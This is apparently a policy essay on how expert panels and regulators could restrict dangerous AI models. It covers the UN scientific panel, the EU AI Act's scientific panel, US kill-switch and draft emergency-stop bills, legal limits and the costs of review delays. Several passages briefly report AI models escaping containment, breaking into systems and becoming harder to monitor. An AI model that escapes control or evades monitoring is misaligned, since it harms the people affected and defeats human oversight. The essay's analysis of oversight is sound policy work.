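The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which covered the first report, sets out the dissent rule for the Safety Report. The chair tries to get the national advisers to agree and decides if they can't. Advisers who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. This gives the chair a lot of power over the text but prevents any government from blocking a sentence.

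The UN panel has a broader mandate from governments but has met more political opposition. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allows at most two members of the same nationality or employer and requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The Assembly approved the 40 names in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine abstained over a possible conflict involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. The Inquirer reported that an American delegate objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. The United States also declined to back the Safety Report's second edition, so the country where companies build most of the leading models supports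 neither assessment.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the panel did not publish its members' individual interests. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, puts its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues say these omissions are not evidence of capture. But the missing information would let outsiders check for it, and the panel could publish it without changing its findings.

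They also complain that the UN panel gave frontier models and catastrophic risk more space than everyday harms, which matches the research interests of some of its best-known members. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had recommended that a UN process cover AI broadly while a separate group of scientists assessed advanced systems every year. The UN panel and the Safety Report now have roughly those roles, but they share people. Besides Bengio, the overlap includes Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who sit on the panel and are senior advisers to the Safety Report. At least six of the Safety Report's writers also took part in the Delphi study. Such overlap isn't suspicious in a small field, but when the three publications agree, a legislator should count them as fewer than three independent opinions.

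### Whether consensus hides warnings

The General Assembly asked the UN panel to summarize existing research, and the panel describes its task as documenting both consensus and disagreement. Its report represents a "broad consensus", but Tucker and colleagues think it smoothed away the disagreements. At the July briefing, Ressa said that forty scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She described the result as the minimum level of the panel's concern.

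Climate science has the longest record of this problem. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists could not agree on how to model it. The top of the range was therefore lower than the 88 centimetres in the 2001 report, although many researchers were becoming more worried about the ice. *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), by Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues, argued that the search for agreement had hidden the most important uncertainty. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013) reviewed a wider set of climate predictions and concluded that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", partly because they value restraint.

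The IPCC did warn in its 2007 summary that sea level could rise further, but it put no number on the larger rise. Officials planning a sea wall need a number, and the highest one available was 59 centimetres. In the same assessment, the IPCC also overstated a danger by saying that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim it withdrew in 2010. So drafting by committee doesn't always produce cautious claims, although dramatic claims usually get checked more than mild ones.

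Governments can also make a report more cautious. They approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and in 2014 they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, though the full report kept the material. Approving a text makes it harder for governments to disown it, and the scientists can refuse changes that contradict the underlying chapters. Bengio said at the July briefing that people who had seen this "political wrangling" advised the UN panel to keep science and policy apart. The panel says it had full discretion over its content. It may have avoided government editing, but its members can still soften a text while negotiating with each other.

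Later climate reports handled sea level better. In 2021 the IPCC gave an agreed likely range and included the minority's warning that a rise of nearly two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. An AI panel could do the same by publishing every member's estimate without names. It could also publish preliminary drafts, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested for the UN panel's working groups. Readers could then see which warnings were weaker in the final version.

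### When legislators need to see the disagreement

Suppose a safety rule would cost $20 billion and prevent a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. On expected costs alone, the rule is worth having if the chance of the disaster is above 2%. If the panel's estimates run from 4% to 20%, the members disagree a lot about the risk but all support the rule, so a single average is enough. If the estimates run from 0.5% to 20%, the members disagree about whether the rule is worth the money. An average of 8% would hide that disagreement, which matters most for the vote.

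Disagreement about AI is often of this second kind. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave AI about a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, and few people changed their minds. Legislators would have learned less from a single combined estimate than from the two separate ones.

Giving dissent too much space is risky. Tobacco companies spent decades paying people to cast doubt on whether smoking caused cancer, and requiring the report to include every objection would reward anyone who did the same for AI. A panel can guard against this by stating how many members share a dissent, what evidence they rely on and who pays them.

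The panel should also ask dissenters what would change their minds. If two members disagree about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, a laboratory study might settle it, and legislators could pay for the study or require the developer to cooperate. If they agree on the danger but one would accept it to get new medicines, more research won't settle the disagreement, and the elected members should decide.

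## Turning an expert finding into a binding restriction

After an expert panel finds a model dangerous, someone with legal authority has to act on the finding, and a company with billions at stake may fight the order in court. The European Union has a written procedure for this, while the United States has rival proposals and the precedent of the June order against Anthropic.

### Europe's Scientific Panel

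The European Commission appointed 60 experts to the AI Act's Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Members can't work for an AI provider, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interests.

The panel's powers come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Suppose some members suspect that a model could help someone make a pathogen and want to see the developer's internal records. The member in charge of the task, the rapporteur, can ask the AI Office to get the records if at least a third of the members (20 of the 60) agree. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. It can refuse but must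 give reasons.

The panel can also issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's test for systemic risk. An alert needs the votes of a simple majority of all members, which is 31 however many take part, so being absent has the same effect as voting against. If only 45 experts vote, for example, 69% of them must be in favour. The panel's own rules may soften this requirement with a "silence procedure", which usually counts members who raise no objection as agreeing.

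Only the rapporteur and the task's contributors, of whom there are normally two, may see the records a company hands over. At least 28 of the 31 votes for an alert would therefore come from people who rely on their colleagues' account of those records, so those votes would add little independent evidence.

The AI Office has two weeks to act on an alert or close it. That period starts only when the alert is complete, so officials can gain time by asking for more information. The regulation does not require them to explain why they closed an alert.

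If the AI Office decides to act, the Commission can demand information, test the model or classify it as posing systemic risk. It can tell the developer to reduce a risk if its tests have raised a "serious and substantiated concern", and to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The AI Act calls these demands "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The developer has about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, which normally stays in force unless the court suspends it.

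EU law makes it hard to give experts the final decision. In the Meroni judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice held that EU institutions may delegate clearly defined tasks to outside bodies but not wide discretion over policy. The court allowed more discretion in 2014, when it let an EU financial agency ban short selling in emergencies because the law set strict conditions and courts could review the ban. On this basis, a panel could probably apply a precise limit, but it could hardly be allowed to weigh a model's benefits against its dangers for the whole EU.

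### The first test of the European procedure

The European Commission reports that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, the difficulty of monitoring them and recursive self-improvement. Members then contributed questions to requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

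The Commission has not mentioned any qualified alert in its accounts of the panel's work. The experts seem to have influenced the inquiry informally, which probably saved time but let officials set the pace. If the panel had issued a complete alert on 9 October, the AI Office would have had to act on it or close it by 23 October.

The Commission may also lack the power to go much further. The Act's definition of a serious incident fits escapes during testing poorly. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) report wider doubts about how far the EU's powers extend in such cases. The same doubts apply to Google, whose Gemini model got into three real companies' systems during a security test.

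Staffing also limits the Commission. Its evaluation unit had 36 people on 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to demand access to models, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In the open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and their supporters ask the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare about their own models. They also urge the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Without enough engineers, the Commission would struggle to prove a "serious and substantiated concern" to a court.

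### American designs for an emergency stop

The European procedure could take months, which is too slow if a model is already attacking hospitals. The closest thing the United States has to an emergency stop is the export-control power that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. Orders under this power take effect immediately, and the 2018 export-control law exempts them from the ordinary court review of agency actions, so a company has little recourse except a constitutional claim.

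A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would create a power specifically for AI. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that they introduced it in July, days after news of the break-in at Hugging Face. Developers of the most powerful models would have to build in a way to shut them down or face penalties of up to $2 million a day. In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The government's cybersecurity agency would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

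Under this design, officials issue the order first and defend it in court afterward. Unless Congress wrote a different rule, a company could challenge the order under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on agency decisions. The judge would ask whether the department had considered the evidence and explained its decision rationally. The department could show this much more easily than it could prove that the model was dangerous.

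Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico published in October, would require a judge's decision before the government could block a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above California's thresholds of $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, which would then have to petition a federal court. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reports that a judge in Washington, D.C., would decide.

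*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft bill does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

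| | June export order | Kill-switch bill | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Department of Homeland Security | A federal judge | European Commission |
| What they must find | Under the probable legal basis, that the activity could contribute to weapons of mass destruction | An emergency such as a loss of control, as defined in later rules | An imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries, from one of three causes | "Necessary and appropriate"; for risk-reduction measures, a serious concern raised by testing |
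| Who goes to court first | The company, with limited grounds | The company | The government | The company |
| Usual route of challenge | A constitutional claim | Federal court, under the general law on agencies | The federal appeals court in Washington | The EU's General Court |

### How much proof to require

In most American civil cases, a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than false. That standard could be far too demanding for an emergency stop. Suppose the evidence gives a 30% chance that a model can carry out an attack costing $40 billion, and that suspending it for a month would cost $2 billion. Suspension would avoid $12 billion in expected damage, six times its cost, and would be worthwhile at any chance above 5%. But a judge applying the civil standard would refuse, because the model probably couldn't carry out the attack. Another judge might decide that a 30% chance is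 itself an imminent risk. The thresholds in Anthropic's draft specify how large the harm must be, but the words "foreseeable" and "imminent" don't specify how likely it must be.

The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have fallen short of those thresholds. Politico noted that none of the summer's incidents appeared to have caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government would have had to convince a judge that the same agents might soon do something far worse.

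Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved, because the department had switched off the company's two newest models without giving details of the danger, and a judge could have demanded the evidence. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used" and compared the proposal to emergency rules on workplace safety.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas some AI disasters could not be undone. Mowshowitz wants the government to take the model down first and argue afterwards in a quick court challenge.

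Under American safety law, some inspectors can stop dangerous work themselves, while others need a court order. A factory inspector who finds an imminent danger must ask the Labor Department to go to court, where a judge can issue an order lasting up to five days before hearing from the employer. A mine inspector can order everyone out immediately, and the owner can appeal later. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a similar power to halt surface mining, partly because the owner could get a prompt hearing afterwards. Congress could let officials suspend an AI model for a few days and require them to persuade a judge before extending the order. A dangerous model would then be out of use while the case was argued, and a mistaken suspension would cost the company a few days of revenue.

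Cimino also said that the draft would leave export controls in place, although its text bars any other agency from suspending a model. If Cimino is right, a future administration could avoid the judge by repeating the June order, but if the bar applies as written, a slow court procedure might be the only way left to suspend a model. Cimino promised clearer wording on state laws and further discussion of the court's standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order directly, and Lori Trahan's November revisions would add corrective orders for lesser failings.

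### How often officials follow advice

Experts' lack of formal power may matter little if officials nearly always follow their recommendations. The FDA's advisory committees offer the best long record of how often officials do. Audrey Zhang and colleagues (2019) examined committee recommendations from 2008 to 2015 and found that the agency departed from 22% of them. In three-quarters of those disagreements, the FDA was stricter than its advisers.

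C. Joseph Ross Daval and colleagues (2023) found that the FDA's decisions matched 88% of committee votes from 2010 to 2021. The agency approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported, but also about a third of those they opposed. The two studies differ on the agency's strictness, perhaps because a company that loses a vote can later win approval with more evidence.

Agreement this high can make the advisers seem more influential than they are. FDA staff and committee members read the same trials, so they would often agree even if neither listened to the other. The agency also chooses the questions and decides which drugs to send to a committee, so it can avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA held 50 committee meetings in 2012 and only 18 in 2021.

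In November 2020, ten of eleven FDA advisers said the main trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, was not good evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway the following June, relying on its effect on plaques in the brain. Three advisers resigned, and the manufacturer abandoned the drug in 2024.

The United States handles aircraft accidents differently. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot order an airline or manufacturer to change anything. The law requires the Transportation Department to answer each of the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days, and the board reports that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. A published refusal can badly embarrass an official after the next crash. The EU could copy this by requiring the AI Office to explain publicly why it closed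 an alert.

Both American bodies advise agencies that already have the power to act. A company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so a sceptical official can block the drug just by withholding approval. An AI developer in the United States, by contrast, can release a model unless someone stops it, and the experts who advise against release are usually advising the company that wants to release it.

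### Company boards

Google announced an eight-member advisory council on AI in March 2019. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. The council had no authority independent of Google, which dissolved it nine days after announcing it, before the first of four meetings planned for that year.

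Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, took its ethics board more seriously. In 2019 the company accepted the board's advice to keep face recognition off its cameras. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to put such drones in schools despite the vote. Nine of the twelve board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The resignations had more effect than the vote, but the members who left could not use that leverage again.

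Even legal control may not be enough. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's parent nonprofit used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned with a mostly new board. The directors had given the public almost no explanation, which made it hard for outsiders to support them. A company that wanted its board's refusals to last would have to accept in advance that it might lose staff, investors and a product launch.

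### Free speech and AI research

Any American restriction would also have to survive a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment protects scientific publication and at least some computer code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program. A trial court and an appeals panel ruled for him, but the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, so that opinion isn't binding precedent. The government later relaxed its rules.

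Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, infer from such cases that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train models, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think it probably does not protect a model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, because the weights don't communicate anything from one person to another. This distinction is untested. Courts have usually let the government regulate what code does, even when they treat the code as speech. In 2001, for example, an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

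The government would therefore have a much better chance of defending a ban on releasing a model that breaks into networks than a ban on publishing a paper about training models cheaply. Courts presume that an order forbidding publication in advance, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. Mark and Scher explain that the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety to justify one. It failed in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to block a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, relying partly on a statute on nuclear secrets, but it dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

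A limit on large training runs would restrict conduct more than publication, so it should be easier to defend than a limit on papers. Mark and Scher think rules that require approval before release are also more likely to survive a legal challenge, because they can include procedural protections. In 1965 the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves and prove their case. If judges treated releasing a model as speech, officials might need to meet similar conditions. Anthropic's draft would come closer to meeting them than the kill-switch bill, because it requires the government to go to court first.

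### Giving power to an agency or panel

A restriction also needs a clear basis in statute. American courts let Congress delegate decisions if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them, and have not struck down a federal law for lacking one since 1935. The Supreme Court confirmed this lenient test in a 2025 case about telephone subsidies. It also allowed the Federal Communications Commission to rely on a private company's calculations, because the commission kept the final decision. A law could probably use private verifiers for AI in the same way, but a verifier that could ban a model by itself would be more vulnerable to legal challenge.

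Courts are much stricter when an agency claims a sweeping new power under an old law. Under the "major questions" doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to climate rules in 2022, an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that approval rules for AI would need new legislation. The doctrine would also be an obvious argument against using a 2018 export law to switch off a language model.

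In June 2024, the Supreme Court ended the forty-year-old practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. If Congress told an agency to stop models that pose an "unreasonable risk", judges would now decide for themselves what the phrase means. They still defer to an agency's technical findings, such as whether a model can break into a hospital network, and Congress can still expressly ask an agency to define a term. The kill-switch bill seems to do this by having the cybersecurity agency set the details. Anthropic's draft would remove even the deference on technical findings, so a judge would have to choose between the government's engineers and the company's.

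A panel with binding powers would face a further difficulty, because people who exercise significant federal power are legally "officers", whom the president or a department head must appoint. Insurers must cover the treatments and tests rated highly by the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of volunteer medical experts, and the panel nearly lost that power because of the appointment rule. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement 6 to 3, largely because the health secretary can dismiss the members and block their recommendations before they take effect. Congress could set up an AI panel in the same way, but its refusals would bind developers only as long as a politician allowed it.

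Officials who supervise an expert panel can change its advice completely by replacing its members. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of a committee that advises on vaccines and appointed replacements, several of whom had criticised vaccines.

Congress cannot easily protect the head of an AI agency from being fired by the president. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has held that the president can fire an agency's sole director for any reason if the agency has substantial executive power. A 1935 decision let Congress give members of some multi-member commissions more protection from dismissal. But in 2025 the court allowed President Trump to remove several commissioners while they challenged their dismissals, and agreed to reconsider the 1935 decision. An AI regulator would be fragile if its independence depended on that protection.

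Congress could make interference visible by requiring the agency to publish a panel's finding before overruling it, give written reasons within a fixed time and send the confidential evidence to a congressional committee. The president could still dismiss an official who wanted to stop a model, but members of Congress would know what the experts had found.

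## Keeping review from holding up useful work

Publishing findings, giving written reasons and going to court all take time, during which nobody can use a model that may turn out to be harmless. This delay is the easiest drawback of review to see, because an applicant can count the days. Reviewers also refuse some good projects, which loses all of their benefits rather than a few weeks' worth. Other projects never reach a reviewer, because the people who thought of them expected a long wait or a refusal and did something else.

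Projects that nobody proposes leave almost no records. In *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (Pearce, 2026), the engineer Joshua Pearce describes the harm from medical ethics review as "measured not in headlines but in absences", such as trials that never enrolled a patient. Some of the missing projects were presumably dangerous, and discouraging those is a benefit. A regulator could ask AI developers which plans they had dropped, but developers who dislike regulation would have a reason to exaggerate.

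### How long review boards take

The best evidence on delay comes from the boards that review research on people. Sometimes dozens of boards review the same study, and comparing their results shows how much the outcome depends on the board.

*How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues, 2020) tracks the approval of a study that collected data on patients with brain injuries. The 66 hospitals, in 18 countries, waited a median of 114 days for approval. The shortest wait was one day, in Serbia and Romania, and the longest was 535 days, in Britain. No board rejected the study, although some asked for changes or had questions about blood samples and scans. Fourteen countries classified it as purely observational, while France and Hungary classified it as interventional, which usually means stricter rules.

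American hospitals have shown similar variation. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* reports on 68 hospitals that took between 1 and 303 days to approve one study. Some review boards exempted it, most gave it a shorter "expedited" review, and 17% sent it to the full board. In *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, Silberman and Kahn (2011) examined 52 studies and found that boards given identical plans sometimes demanded different and even competing changes. They concluded that the boards impose unnecessary burdens, but that the evidence was too limited to estimate their size.

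The board may also cause only part of a delay. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* describes a study at 14 American hospitals, where researchers took an average of 45 days to submit their application. The boards approved it in 14 days, and the hospitals took another 30 to begin. An instant decision would have shortened the process by only about a sixth.

Delays in medicine can be fatal. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that wants faster ethics review, cites an estimate that delays to ISIS-2, a major heart-attack trial published in 1988, caused several thousand deaths. Whether review boards still cause such delays is disputed. Min-Fu Tsan, who defends the current system, objected that Pearce had no data showing that boards slow trials. Pearce's reply, *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* (2026), cites a "real-time" board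 that cut its turnaround from 63 days to 18.8. Boards can therefore work much faster, but this helps patients only if the trial is otherwise ready to start.

### Whether a single board saved time

One remedy for conflicting decisions is to let a single board decide for every site. In January 2018, the NIH began requiring this for most multi-site studies it funds, and a similar rule for other federally funded research took effect two years later.

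*The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* (Serdoz, Edwards and colleagues, 2022) reports data from an online platform for managing studies in which a single ethics board reviews the research for several sites. The board typically approved the lead site in 33 days and each additional site within 12 days of receiving its application. But in 2020 a median of 108 days passed between the lead site's approval and another site's application. Local offices typically spent 17 of those days on their own reviews, and the lead researchers spent 16 preparing the application. Serdoz and colleagues suspect that local researchers spent much of the remaining time working through their own institutions' procedures.

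Many institutions also repeat the review they have supposedly handed over. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) explains that a hospital remains responsible for research on its premises, so it needs to know what its staff are doing. Some hospitals go much further and check the whole study against the federal rules again. Participants in the workshop the paper reports on thought that the single board often created more work than it saved for low-risk studies, which most institutions approve in under two weeks.

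Results elsewhere are mixed. In a trial of flu vaccines, sites that handed their review to another board got approval in an average of 81 days, compared with 121 for the others, according to IFP. The University of Alabama at Birmingham runs a central board for a network of dental practices. Its evaluation covering 2014 to 2025 found that the board had not sped up initial approvals but had made later changes and renewals easier. *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study* (Lamers-Johnson, Will and colleagues, 2023) found that approval took longest at sites using the standard national agreement for relying on another board. Those sites may have been slower for other reasons, since the agreements were not randomly assigned. *A Scoping Review on Bioethics Challenges of Conducting Clinical Research* found too little data to determine whether central or local review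 is more efficient.

The European brain-injury study suggests why the results differ. The median wait was 98 days in countries where one central approval covered every hospital, 104 days where each hospital then checked only whether it could carry out the study, and 189 days where each hospital then repeated the full review. Countries that used only local boards were fastest, at 50 days. These countries differ in many other ways, but the figures fit the American experience that a central board saves little time if local boards repeat its work. An AI developer would face the same problem if a federal reviewer, several states and the EU each insisted on running the same tests.

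### What a second veto does

Repeated review also changes which projects get through. Suppose one body approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, and a legislature adds a second, equally accurate body that judges independently.

| Rule | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 80% | 20% |
| Both must approve | 64% | 4% |
| Either can approve | 96% | 36% |

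If both must approve, a good project passes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and a bad one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If either approval is enough, a project fails only when both refuse it, which happens to 4% of good projects and 64% of bad ones.

The value of a second veto depends on how common bad projects are. If 10 of 100 proposals are bad, and one body approves 72 good projects and 2 bad ones, requiring a second body's approval as well reduces those numbers to about 58 and 0.4. The second veto stops nine good projects for every additional bad one. That could be a sensible trade for experiments that might start a pandemic, but it is a bad one for software that sorts mail.

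If both bodies relied on the same test report from the developer and always agreed, adding the second veto would stop no additional bad projects and would only make the applicant wait longer.

Letting either body approve a project creates a different danger, since researchers refused by one can go to the other. IFP wants university researchers to be free to choose any board that meets federal standards, so that boards compete on speed and quality. It answers fears of lower standards by saying that every board must follow the same rules and that a failed audit can put a board out of business. But if each board independently approved 20% of bad projects, letting researchers try a second board after a refusal would raise the share approved to 36%, even if both boards were honest. Requiring applicants to disclose earlier refusals would help.

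### When a delay is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a model would cause serious harm, q the chance that review would prevent that harm, and H the size of the harm. Let c be the benefit lost on each day of delay and T the number of days. On expected values, review pays when

p × q × H > c × T.

Suppose a model is worth $10 million a day to its users and developer, and review takes 30 days. The delay costs $300 million. If the model has a probability p of causing a $10 billion disaster without review, and review has a 50% chance of preventing that disaster, then review is worth $5 billion × p. This exceeds the cost of the delay only if p is greater than 6%.

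A ninety-day review of the same quality would need p to exceed 18%. A quicker review isn't always better, because it may be less likely to prevent the disaster. A ten-day review with only a 10% chance of preventing it would need p to exceed 10%, a higher threshold than the thirty-day review has. T counts only the days that review adds, so if the developer needed 20 of the 30 days to finish the product anyway, the threshold would fall to 2%.

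The rule leaves out wrong refusals, which can matter as much as waiting. Suppose reviewers also refuse one harmless model in ten, and each refusal loses $3 billion of benefits. The expected loss from these refusals is then $300 million × (1 − p), on top of the $300 million from waiting, so p has to exceed about 11%. Counting projects that nobody proposes would raise the threshold further, by an unknown amount.

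Irreversible harm is a reason for a lower threshold, because a developer can release a delayed model next month, but nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. A legislature that counted each dollar of irreversible damage as three dollars would lower the threshold in the original example from 6% to 2%.

Dollars are a poor measure when both delay and accidents can kill people. If a medical model would save two people a day, a thirty-day review would leave sixty people to die whom the model could have saved. If that review had a 50% chance of preventing an accident that would kill 10,000 people, it would save more lives than it lost, on average, as long as the probability of the accident without review exceeded 1.2%. The people who die waiting would be much harder to identify than the victims of an accident, so officials may be tempted to ignore them.

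Another omission is competition. If a rival is about to release a model with the same dangerous ability, holding back the first model may prevent little harm, in which case q is lower than the quality of the review suggests.

### Review periods and the pace of AI

METR measures progress with a "time horizon", the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the best models' horizon grows by a factor of 2^(T/131) during a delay of T days.

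| Process | Approximate length | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office's limit for acting on an alert | 14 days | 1.08 times |
| Longest access period under the June executive order | 30 days | 1.2 times |
| Ordinary limit for the new American pathogen reviews | 90 days | 1.6 times |
| From Newsom's veto to California's SB 53 | 1 year | 7 times |
| From the AI Act's proposal to its entry into force | 3.3 years | Over 500 times |

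A thirty-day review can finish while its findings still describe roughly the current generation of models, but a statute that named a particular test score could be out of date before it took effect. Even modest rules take years. The single-board requirement mostly changed who did the paperwork, yet the American government first proposed it in July 2011 and it didn't take effect until January 2020.

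The last row of the table is only an illustration, since the horizon grew more slowly before 2023. The recent rate looks fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated it in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, and one plausible error in the human times would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

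Equal multiples in task length also don't always represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from three-minute to thirty-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from thirty-minute to five-hour tasks.

The doubling time may also now be shorter than 131 days. METR warned in January that its tests contained few tasks the newest models could not do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities useful for AI research were becoming harder to measure. If the doubling time had fallen to 65 days, the horizon would grow by 38% during a thirty-day review and more than double during a ninety-day one.

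### Ways to shorten review, and how they fail

Exempting low-risk work saves the most time when it works, as it did for gene splicing. But someone has to decide that a project qualifies, and that decision can become a review of its own. IFP describes a study of a rare disease that used only stored samples. Such studies normally qualify for an exemption or expedited review, but the university made the researchers use its own application writer, who took six months to produce a first draft, and approval took two and a half years in all. An independent board told IFP that it would almost certainly have exempted the study, in about seven days for $1,105.

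Expedited review can also hold up useful work. Mount Sinai's *IRB 2024 Annual Dashboard* shows that expedited reviews at the New York medical school took a median of 62 days, three days longer than reviews by the full board. Exemptions, on the other hand, can cover something dangerous, such as a small model trained solely to find flaws in hospital software. Self-classification backed by audits and penalties, as in the new American pathogen policy, would reduce both problems.

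Deadlines, such as China's thirty-day limits, give reviewers a reason to start. Without that pressure, paperwork can take much longer, as it did at StrokeNet, an American network for stroke trials. Its hospitals originally took a median of about a month to sign agreements to rely on a central board. When the network asked them to renew, they took more than 100 days on average. Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Ten years of Central IRB review*, think the hospitals were slow to renew because the old agreements still had a long time to run, although many of the contact details were also out of date.

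Reviewers can evade a deadline by declaring an application incomplete or by refusing it before they have finished reviewing it. They can also meet the deadline by running fewer tests, which lowers q. If an agency published its total review times, including the days when it had stopped the clock, it would be easier to spot reviewers declaring applications incomplete to gain time.

Approval by default goes further and lets a project proceed if the reviewers miss their deadline. An American drug company can begin testing a new drug on people thirty days after applying to the FDA unless the agency objects, though a review board must also approve the trial. This works because the FDA has enough staff to read the applications and can halt a trial later. Suppose an AI agency wrongly approves 20% of the bad models it reviews, and it can review ten models a month but receives fifteen. Five are then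 approved unread, and the share of bad models approved rises to about 47%. Developers could deliberately cause such a backlog by submitting enormous files. For the most dangerous models, it would be safer to send overdue applications to a senior official, who would have to decide within a few days and publicly explain the delay.

Provisional approval lets people get some of the benefit while testing continues. The FDA approves certain drugs on early evidence and requires the company to confirm the benefit later. Aducanumab reached patients this way, and its manufacturer abandoned the drug before finishing the confirming study. An AI developer would also have less reason to finish testing quickly once it was earning money from its model. By the time the tests were complete, hospitals might depend on the model, and officials would find it hard to withdraw it. If the developer had published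 the model's files, officials could not withdraw it at all, so provisional approval makes sense only for models that run on the developer's own computers.

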